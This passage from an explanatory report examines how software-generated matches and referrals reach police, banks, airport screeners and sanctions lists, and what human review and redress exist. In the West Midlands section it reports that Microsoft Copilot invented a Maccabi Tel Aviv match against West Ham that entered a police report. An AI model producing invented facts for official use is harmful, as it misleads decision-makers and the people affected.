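| *Ackerman*, Tenth Circuit | Yes, for the unmatched attachments | Admitted in the end, because investigators had acted in good faith |
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit | Yes | Excluded |
| *Maher*, Second Circuit | Yes | Admitted |
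| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit | Yes | Admitted |
| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Johnson*, D.C. Circuit | Undecided | Admitted |

Only Wilson got the evidence excluded, and a California appeal court had already upheld his conviction in a separate state case over the same files. Maher won on the principle, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024), but failed to get the evidence excluded. The disagreement matters more to officers deciding what to do next than to most defendants.

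The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) shows why reading a referral closely matters. Google matched 156 files in one account. An employee opened 31 of them, and the report identified which ones. A clearing house employee opened only the same 31, but a detective in Chesapeake, Virginia, opened at least three of the others. Had she chosen from the 31, she could have relied on what the Google employee had seen. The court also noted that it had no evidence of how often Google's software matched files that weren't identical, although the trial judge had called the software "exceedingly reliable".

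Officers have good reason to look at the files before asking for a warrant to search someone's home, since a look could clear an innocent person. Getting a warrant to open the files first gives the same protection and shouldn't be hard. When a prosecutor raised the issue in Johnson's case, Sullivan wrote a new affidavit that left out everything he had seen. The magistrate judge thought it established probable cause but refused to sign, because he considered Google's earlier review of known material sufficient. Sullivan then opened the rest of the files.

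The D.C. Circuit had doubts about that reasoning because Google's video software also flags altered copies and videos that only partly match. It knew of no court that had extended the private search rule to inexact matches. It left the question open and upheld the conviction because the detective had relied on the magistrate judge in good faith. The rule would be even harder to apply to AI classifiers, which flag images that nobody has classified. Police have no private viewing to repeat unless an employee looks at such an image before sending the report.

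### What the reports cost police

Unopened files also take longer to assess. In regions that require a warrant, an officer may have to write an affidavit just to find out whether a report concerns a crime. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University studied the system in 2024 and found that investigators struggled most to tell urgent reports from the rest. Two reports could look alike even though only one would lead to a child who was still being abused. Platforms also sometimes failed to record that an employee had viewed a file, which left police unsure whether they could open it.

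The clearing house received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and reached 485,000 in the first half of 2025. These figures mostly cover what people make or try to make with AI, and are not a count of reports written by software. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent most of the previous year's more than one million AI-related reports, after scanning material collected to train its models. The clearing house couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the images came from.

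Automated moderation also adds to the load. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, an investigator from the state's child exploitation task force testified in February 2026 that many of the company's tips were useless. Software may not be the only cause, since a 2024 law widened what platforms must report and raised the fines for failing to report it. A platform risks a penalty and public disgrace if it misses a real case but faces almost no consequences for an unnecessary report.

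A referral produced by software may seriously harm the person reported. In 2021, according to a *New York Times* report the following year, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's groin infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. A Google employee reviewed them but could not see the doctor's request. The company closed the father's account, and police obtained a warrant for its contents. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. Human review at each stage was not enough to prevent the mistake.

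### Whose suspicion does a bank report?

Banks face similar incentives. American rules require a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of wrongdoing. A bank can have "reason to suspect" even if no employee is suspicious, so an alert that nobody read could count against it later. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included leaving most of its transactions outside its automated monitoring, and no bank has paid a comparable amount for reporting too much.

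The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that rate held across all the banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry from an investigator. Banks have an interest in showing that the system is wasteful, and agencies can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the true rate of use was probably higher. Even so, most reports apparently stayed in a database until someone had another reason to look at them.

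Referrals produced by software can still do harm. In the case of Ellen Brandt, the invented machinery dealer, a report sat in a queue until a different program moved it up. An analyst who finds a bank's report beside a possible name match has two reasons for concern, and may not realise that software supplied both.

British law makes people responsible for reporting suspected money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee of a bank or similar business who knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, commits an offence by failing to report it. The report goes to the firm's *nominated officer*, who must consider it alongside other information the firm holds and decide whether to send it to the National Crime Agency. Firms may use software to find unusual transactions, but the regulations give the final decision to the officer.

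The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease isn't enough. A convincing machine-written summary could easily produce suspicion in that sense, so an officer who read only the summary would probably satisfy the law. An officer who forwarded a batch of alerts unread would not have suspected anyone, although the agency would receive identical forms from both officers.

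Customers have occasionally forced a bank to prove that one of its staff suspected them. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed their payments while it reported them. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to prove at trial that it had suspected them, and in 2012 a judge accepted that its nominated officer had. Parliament has since protected firms from civil claims over such reports made in good faith. The protection is sensible, but it makes courts less likely to ask who, if anyone, had the suspicion.

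A British report can delay a payment immediately. If a bank wants protection from prosecution for making a payment, it asks the National Crime Agency for consent and must normally hold the payment for up to seven working days. A refusal extends the delay by 31 days, and a court can extend it further. During that time the customer may be unable to pay staff or complete a house purchase, and the bank may be forbidden to explain why, even though no court has found any wrongdoing.

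The EU addresses automation more directly in an anti-money-laundering regulation that will apply from July 2027. Firms may let AI systems make decisions, but decisions to refuse a customer, end the relationship or change the level of checks require meaningful human intervention. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the result. The list of decisions doesn't include filing a suspicion report, and the right to an explanation expressly excludes such reports. Secrecy justifies withholding the explanation, since a launderer could otherwise find out about an investigation by asking. It is a poor reason for not requiring human review, because an employee could review a report without telling the customer.

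General data protection law might fill that gap. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders relied heavily on it. A suspicion report less clearly counts as a decision, because most recipients do not act on it.

### Airline passengers and the five wrong matches in six

When software flags an airline passenger, a 2016 EU directive requires a person to review the match individually before it goes to the police or another authority. Airlines send booking data, including names, routes, payment details and luggage, to a national *passenger information unit*. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with patterns set in advance, and its staff review any matches. An authority that receives a match may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger solely because of the automated result.

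The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged its country's version of this system, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. For example, governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and may not routinely monitor every flight within the EU.

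The judges were concerned about mistakes, noting that in 2018 and 2019 individual review showed at least five out of every six people identified by the automated processing were wrong matches. Booking data often lacks a date of birth, so a traveller with a common name can easily match someone else's record.

Suppose the software produces 600 matches, of which 500 are wrong and 100 are right. If the reviewer approved them all, police would receive 600 names, 83% of them wrong. If the reviewer kept every right match and caught half of the wrong ones, police would receive 350 names, of which 250, or 71%, would be wrong. Catching nine in ten wrong matches would still leave 50 wrong names among 150, or a third. To bring the share down to about 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 99 in every 100 wrong matches.

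According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and units passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, that means 5,900 matches and 1,100 referrals, so reviewers discarded about 81% of the matches, close to the Court's five in six.

Reviewers who reject that many matches are doing more than signing off on them. The figures don't show how many of the 1,100 had done anything. They also don't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed, because the reviewers themselves decided which matches counted as wrong. To find out, authorities would have to trace the outcome of each referral and recheck a sample of the rejected matches.

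The judgment also bars units from using self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weight, without human intervention and review, because the directive requires criteria set in advance. The Court added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result effectively.

Reviewers must work from clear and objective criteria and keep records that let others check their work. They must not pass on a match unless they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. An authority that receives a referral must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's result. These rules address the problem of each side relying on the other unusually well, because they specify who checks and to what standard. They work only while units have enough reviewers.

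### The match that West Ham never played

No comparable rule governed the advice that West Midlands Police gave about a football match in Birmingham. On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that Birmingham City Council had banned Maccabi's supporters on the advice of a *safety advisory group* of local bodies, which had acted on a recommendation from the police (Hansard, 2026).

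Police had reason for concern. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes intelligence from early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Officers still planned at first for away supporters to attend. They changed their minds after studying the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 and holding a video call with Dutch police on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took handwritten notes later threw them away.

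Police briefed the advisory group on 7 October. Two days later its chair asked them for a "slightly more clear rationale", because some members had challenged the idea of a ban. A senior officer replied on 10 October with a letter that exaggerated what Maccabi's supporters had done in Amsterdam. On 16 October the group advised that the supporters should receive no tickets. After an outcry, it arranged to reconsider the risk on 24 October and asked police to put their evidence in writing.

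According to the written report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, records that a member of the force told inspectors the claim came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was "an AI hallucination". Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, identified seven other inaccuracies in the same document.

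| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police put the number at 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | Police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
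| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

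The invented match is the easiest error to prove but among the least important. It contained no allegation of violence, and removing it would have left the argument for a ban almost unchanged. The claim about the river is far more serious because it presented the victim's side as the attackers. People can also invent facts without Copilot. The force's then chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

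The West Ham match also cannot have caused the original advice, which the group had given eight days before it received the report. Maccabi had meanwhile announced that it would decline any tickets for its supporters. At most, the error could have helped keep the ban in place.

But Copilot's influence may have gone beyond that one sentence. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that some AI-derived material was in the letter of 10 October, written before the group advised a ban. The committee doesn't say which claims came from the query, so outsiders can't judge how much they mattered. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

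Cooke attributed the whole episode to confirmation bias. Officers had come to see Maccabi's supporters as the main danger, and they accepted information that fitted that view. Some of it never passed through the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

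The advisory group didn't supply the missing check. Cooke concluded that police had pressed their case so strongly that members had little choice but to accept it. MPs were more critical of the group, noting that reliable accounts of events in Amsterdam were publicly available. The chair had at least asked for better reasons, but received more assertions instead of better evidence. The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, also reviewed information about Amsterdam and raised no concerns with the committee. He emphasised that the advisory group was accountable for the decision.

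Senior officers then gave Parliament the wrong explanation. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping", not AI. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and the source was a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this and apologise. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs criticised him for not finding out.

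### Where the West Midlands inquiries stand

The inspectorate's final report, published in September, calls for new national guidance on AI in police intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that chief constables put robust checks on risk assessments that staff prepare with AI, and that members of advisory groups declare when they have used it. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

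The disciplinary investigation continues. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. After examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, it saw an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. It is investigating the other two officers for possible misconduct.

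The staff member is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer on these allegations. In its announcement, the IOPC says the 24 October briefing underpinned the ban, which is hard to reconcile with advice given on 16 October. The order of events will matter if a disciplinary panel has to decide what harm the report did.

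### A detective's decisions in Derbyshire

In October 2026 the same watchdog disclosed an investigation into a senior detective in Derbyshire. The IOPC (2026) says the officer allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The officer also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal data. In British policing, a *policy decision* is a senior investigator's recorded choice about how to run a case, such as which suspect to pursue first.

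Derbyshire Constabulary reviewed the officer's use of AI and referred the matter to the watchdog on 23 June. The investigation began in August and covers the officer's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). The officer has received notice of an investigation for alleged gross misconduct. Nobody has made a finding against them, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

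This is a different officer from the Derbyshire detective under criminal investigation over case paperwork. Prosecutors in that inquiry have been contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases it may affect, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the newer case concerns *decision logs*, in which investigators record their reasons at each stage. It adds that defence lawyers may be able to examine such logs.

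Prosecutors and defence lawyers use a decision log to find out what an investigator knew and why they acted. If the detective made each decision and used Copilot only to improve the wording, the log could still be an honest record. If Copilot supplied the reasons afterwards, the log would misrepresent how the investigation proceeded, even if every reason was good. The published allegations could describe either case. Dated prompts could help show which one happened, if the force kept them.

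The force's rules may also become an issue. In May 2025 it had authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition ruled out most of what a detective would need to summarise. The IOPC warned police chiefs in October that unclear policies could lead well-meaning officers into misconduct, and urged them to fit the rules to everyday work. Unclear guidance might excuse an officer for entering the wrong data, but it would be a much weaker excuse for leaving decisions about how to run an investigation to a program.

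## Who decides that a name goes on a list, and how can it come off?

Whoever approves a name for a list is deciding for thousands of organisations, which act on the listing without seeing the evidence for it. A prosecutor can put a weak police file aside, but thin evidence doesn't allow a bank to ignore a sanctions listing or an airline to board someone who is on the no-fly list.

### How a name reaches the US terrorist watchlist

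An entry on the US terrorist watchlist begins with a nomination from an intelligence or law enforcement agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) explains that analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI vet each nomination. Staff at the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, then check that it meets the criteria. The screening centre makes the final decision, according to *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The person who signs off on a listing is therefore an official at the centre, and the listed person will probably never learn that official's name.

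Most watchlist entries require reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism, and enough identifying detail for screeners to recognise them. The watchlist has several parts, and some carry much worse consequences than others.

| Part of the watchlist | What it requires | What can follow for citizens and permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat to aircraft, the homeland or US facilities abroad, or of other violent terrorism the person is able to commit | No flights to, from or over the United States |
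| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Possibly the same treatment as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A connection with a known or suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | Loss of faster airport screening; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

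The centre then sends each part of the watchlist to the agencies that use it. Airport screeners receive the flight lists, while border and visa officials receive more of the watchlist. Local police may discover that a driver they have stopped is on it. They are instructed to approach with caution, contact the centre and not tell the driver. None of these officials reconsiders whether the suspicion was reasonable.

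In a 2014 court case, the government disclosed that it had received 468,749 nominations the previous year, nearly 1,300 a day, and rejected 4,915, or about 1%. As with warrants, a low refusal rate could reflect careful nominators or hurried reviewers. More recently, an official told Fox News (*Maduro indicted in New York, charged with narco-terrorism conspiracy*) that the counterterrorism centre had added more than 85,000 identities to the classified database that supplies the watchlist.

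Reviewers also have more to fear from leaving a name off than from adding a harmless person, because they may have to explain a rejection to Congress but will probably never hear about a mistaken approval. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria a month earlier, and analysts had entered Abdulmutallab in the classified database but not on the watchlist. The government later loosened its rules so that a single credible source could be enough for a nomination.

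### Who signs a sanctions listing?

Investigators in the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control assemble the evidence in a memorandum, which may include classified intelligence and press reports. Government lawyers compare the evidence with the criteria in the relevant executive order, other departments comment, and a senior official, usually the office's director, signs. The official needs only to have reason to believe that the person meets the criteria, a far lower standard than criminal proof.

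As soon as the Treasury publishes the name, banks must block the assets of that person and of any company in which sanctioned people own at least half, even if the company is not on the list. Software that traces ownership can therefore extend the effects of a listing to businesses that no official has named.

In the European Union, a member state or the bloc's foreign policy chief proposes a name. National diplomats examine the supporting file and a draft statement of reasons, and the Council, which represents the 27 governments, must approve the listing unanimously. Ministers often approve listings in writing or without discussion, and the Council's president signs for all of them. Each sanctions programme has its own criteria for listing. For the EU's own terrorist list, a national authority must already have taken a decision against the person based on serious and credible evidence. The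 asset freeze usually takes effect on the day the Official Journal publishes the name or the day after.

A United Nations listing depends even less on one person's signature. A committee of the 15 countries on the Security Council keeps the list of people associated with Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida. One country submits a name with a statement of its case, and the others have ten working days to object. If none does, the name is added. Association includes financing, recruiting for or supplying either group, and the person need not have been convicted of a crime or even charged with one. Once a person is listed, all member states must freeze their assets without delay.

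The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announces one such listing, on 26 March, which imposed an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo on one man. Guyana has no obvious part in the case, but its financial intelligence unit posted the notice on its website because banks there have to act on it too.

### Why the hearing comes afterwards

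People warned of an asset freeze could move their money before it took effect, and American and European courts accept this as a reason not to give notice. The EU's Court of Justice allows the Council to list someone for the first time without a hearing, provided that the Council gives reasons at the same time or soon afterwards. Before deciding to keep the person on the list, the Council must normally disclose any new evidence to them and hear their response.

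The US government gives a different reason for secrecy about the terrorist watchlist. According to GAO, officials worry that telling people their status could reveal how investigators found them and prompt them to destroy evidence or change their behaviour. Unlike the argument for surprise, this reason applies indefinitely. It is weakest for someone on the no-fly list, who learns that something is wrong when an airline refuses them a boarding pass.

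Before a hearing, only the nominator and the officials who approve the listing can catch a mistake. In January 2021, the Treasury sanctioned an oil trader called Alessandro Bazzoni over dealings with Venezuela. It also listed a restaurant in Verona and a graphic design business in Sardinia whose only connection to him was the name. Reuters reported that the Treasury removed both at the end of March. A phone call to the restaurant would probably have revealed the mistake, but officials can't easily make such calls when they must keep a listing secret.

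### What courts have demanded

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent 11 years on the UN's list. The Security Council committee added him in October 2001 for alleged links with Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets without telling him the evidence. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had been unable to defend himself. The European Commission then sent him a short UN summary of the allegations, considered his reply and kept the freeze in place.

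In *Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi again. It held that EU judges must check whether a listing has a sufficiently solid factual basis. If the listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must substantiate them, and the person doesn't have to prove innocence. A single well-supported reason can be enough to uphold a listing. The Court found one allegation against Kadi too vague. Others were specific enough to answer, but he had denied them in detail and nobody had produced evidence to support them.

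The Court recognised that some evidence must stay secret from the listed person. Judges should still see it, decide whether the secrecy is justified, and consider whether a summary would let the person respond. If the authority won't show them the evidence, the judges must decide without it. The UN had already taken Kadi off its list in October 2012, before the ruling, so the ruling mattered more for later cases than for his own.

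*Kadi* is a useful test for any software recommendation. A court can verify little from a network diagram that places someone two links from a terrorist, but could verify much more from records of payments between them. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. The Council had relied on her ownership of one of his companies, but could not show that she still owned it when it listed her. That left only a family relationship, which was not enough. Software that finds associations could easily produce similar cases, in which the link is real but a supporting fact is out of date.

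American courts have paid more attention to procedure. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), 13 Americans whom airlines had refused to carry challenged the government's redress process, which would neither confirm that they were on the no-fly list nor give them reasons. Judge Anna Brown in Oregon held that this violated due process, because people can't correct errors in evidence they know nothing about. The government then told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list and gave the other six some reasons.

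The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* confirms that the government now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the no-fly list if they apply after being refused boarding. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found the revised procedure adequate for the four plaintiffs still in the case, even though the government withheld part of its evidence. People on other parts of the watchlist have had less success in court. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge by 23 citizens who described repeated searches and long delays at the border, holding that such treatment did not take away a liberty that due process protects.

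Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, was in Sudan when FBI agents told him he was on the no-fly list and could not fly home. According to his lawsuit, they questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. He refused, and he alleges that the United Arab Emirates later held and interrogated him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case.

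The government promised not to relist Fikre based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this promise was not enough to end the lawsuit, because the government might still relist him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court let his case continue without deciding whether his listing had been lawful. The ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid review by removing a name just before a judge examines the reasons, though an agency that gives a firmer promise might still succeed.

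### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 an FBI agent in California completed a nomination form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the databases in which she should *not* appear. He did the opposite and unintentionally placed her on the no-fly list.

Ibrahim was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair when she went to San Francisco airport with her teenage daughter on 2 January 2005. Police handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. She flew to Malaysia the next day, but the State Department soon revoked her visa and she could not return to finish her studies in California.

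The agent did not discover his mistake until lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years later. By then Ibrahim had used the government's redress process and received a letter that contained no useful information. The government had also resisted her lawsuit for years, partly by invoking state secrets. At trial it conceded that she was not a threat to national security.

Judge William Alsup ruled for Ibrahim in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) and ordered officials to trace and correct the wrong entries. He compared derogatory information in the government's linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Officials had taken her off the no-fly list long before, but later decisions about her visa still depended on records connected with the first entry.

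No AI was involved in this case. A trained official made the decision, but the form he completed did not match it. A second official who compared the form with his reasons might have asked why he was recommending the most severe list for someone he didn't consider dangerous. Software could easily make that comparison, and this may be one of its better uses in listing. A plain confirmation message, such as "this will stop her boarding any aircraft", could also have exposed the mistake before he submitted the form.

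### What is known about AI in listing

The clearest recent evidence is a request that the FBI sent to technology suppliers in March 2026, described in Reason's *Minority Report* (2026). The FBI's Threat Screening Center wants a system to help with repetitive manual work on large volumes of data. The system should compare new data with existing records and "predict where additional relevant information may be derived". Reason interprets this as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist, but the quoted wording describes only a search for more information. The request also does not show that the FBI has bought or used such a system. The FBI declined to comment.

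A search tool could still influence who goes on the list. If it looks only for material that resembles existing terrorist records, a nominator will receive more evidence of similarity and none to the contrary. The request does require the source of each piece of data to be documented. That would help a signer tell an informant's report from a program's inference, if the signer opens the source.

Officials also choose what such a system looks for. A 2025 presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, directs security agencies towards threats that include "anti-Americanism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The screening centre's document states that it supports work under "NSPM-7", but according to Reason this probably refers to an earlier memorandum on sharing intelligence. Watchlisting rules have long barred nominations based solely on protected speech. That rule would be hard for a signer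 to enforce if a program used people's associations or reading as a proxy for their opinions and the signer saw only a similarity score.

The FBI's public inventory of AI uses includes tools that could provide material for watchlist nominations. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* counts about five new projects that generate leads from suggested facial matches and other data, four already in operation. None of the bureau's high-impact uses had completed the required risk management steps when the inventory came out, with an April 2026 deadline approaching. FedScoop does not link any of these tools to the watchlist.

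Nobody outside the government can establish whether such a connection exists. The Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, has acknowledged withholding some details of its AI uses that it considers sensitive to law enforcement. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the department's 2025 inventory is also incomplete. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

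According to Scripps News' *DHS accused of using surveillance technology to track legal observers* (2026), two women from Maine claim in a lawsuit that Homeland Security uses AI to identify people who record immigration raids, then adds them to a secret database. They say agents threatened to put them in a database of domestic terrorists. The department denies having one. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, quotes that denial alongside a contractor's advertisement for an analyst to "nominate or enhance records of individuals eligible for watchlist" in support of ICE. The advertisement suggests that people, including some outside government, still prepare nominations, but it doesn't specify what software they use.

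*The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) examines the FSPRT, a French database of people suspected of radicalisation. France has disclosed that the database held about 22,000 names in 2020 and that the authorities were actively monitoring 8,000 of them. Officials rank people by how dangerous they seem, but have not published the indicators they use. Anwar and Klonowska argue that algorithms widen suspicion because a loose association can become a reason to intervene. They chose cases that had been publicly reported or leaked, so their findings may not apply to lists about which nothing is public.

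Their other case is Skynet, a US programme that analysed phone data from Pakistan to find members of Al-Qaida. Leaked slides published in 2015 used Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as an example and labelled him a member of Al-Qaida, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who travels to meet militants may have phone records much like a courier's. He sued, but in 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly alleged that the programme had put him on a list of people to kill.

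Even less is public about AI in sanctions work. The Treasury, the Council and the UN committee publish reasons for their listings, but not a systematic account of how staff found the evidence or whether software drafted the summary. The risk from AI is clearest in the EU, where evidence files often consist largely of press articles and web pages. A language model can collect these in minutes, but it could also misread one or make one up, as Copilot made up the West Ham match. Under *Kadi*, the Council would lose a case that depended on an invented article, but only if the listed person sued, and the freeze would usually remain in force in the meantime.

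### How a match spreads

Most organisations that use a sanctions list have to decide whether their customer is the person on it. The man the UN listed in March 2026 has a four-part name, Abd el Hamid, Salim, Ibrahim Brukan and al-Khatouni, and a bank might hold an account under any two of those parts, in several spellings. A program that accepts only exact matches could miss him. After Abdulmutallab's father gave his warning, a State Department search failed to find the son's US visa because someone had misspelled his name. A program that accepts looser matches finds more spelling variants but also flags more innocent people.

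In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, which returned an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury's list. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name.

The credit bureau TransUnion had added the alert as an extra product. Its software compared only first and last names, even when TransUnion also had birth dates and middle names. Ramirez shared his first and last names with two people on the Treasury's list, but was neither of them. TransUnion already had reason to know about the problem, because in 2010 a federal appeals court had upheld a verdict for Sandra Cortez, whom the company had linked with a Colombian woman 27 years younger.

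When Ramirez asked for his credit file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter describing him as a "potential match". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,300, or over $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of the group could not sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members of the group to businesses during the seven months the case examined. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen it. The majority compared this to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that Congress had given consumers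 a right to accurate files and that TransUnion had violated it.

Under this ruling, someone with an alert in their file may have to wait to claim damages until the alert harms them, for example when they next apply for a loan. A person who never asks why a landlord or dealer turned them away may never discover the alert.

The Treasury had listed two other men, so no government official had made a mistake about Ramirez. TransUnion, a private company, created the error, and the dealer treated a possible match as a certain one. Businesses risk heavy penalties if they deal with a sanctioned person, but they usually lose only a sale if they refuse an innocent one. Comparing birth dates would have cleared many of TransUnion's customers at almost no cost. Better software could also weigh addresses, occupations and alternative spellings. But a dealer who sees only the word "match" still couldn't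 judge how likely it was to be wrong.

### Routes off a list

Travellers who have problems can apply to the US redress programme, DHS TRIP. GAO counted about 20,000 inquiries from citizens and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned people who were on the watchlist or whom screeners had confused with someone on it. Of those 289 inquiries, 171 led to no change, 88 led to removal, and nine led to a move to a less severe part of the list. The other 21 came from people who had never been on it.

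Leaving out those 21, about a third of the applicants on the list came off it, which is a high proportion for a list that officials are supposed to review regularly. This does not mean that a third of all entries are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, and some of those removed may have given the government reasonable grounds for suspicion that no longer exist. But it suggests that a fresh look finds entries that routine review missed. Just Security drew a similar inference from a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which urged agencies to strengthen and standardise their periodic reviews.

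| Route | Who reviews the case | What the person learns | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS TRIP, US terrorist watchlist | The agencies that run the watchlist | Usually not whether they are listed | 88 removals and nine downgrades from 289 inquiries |
| Further review, No Fly List | The screening centre, then the head of the airport security agency | Their status and, where possible, reasons | Nine requests for reasons; one downgrade, eight unresolved in September 2023 |
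| Petition, US sanctions | The Treasury, then a court | Unclassified reasons | Hundreds of removals a year, for many different reasons |
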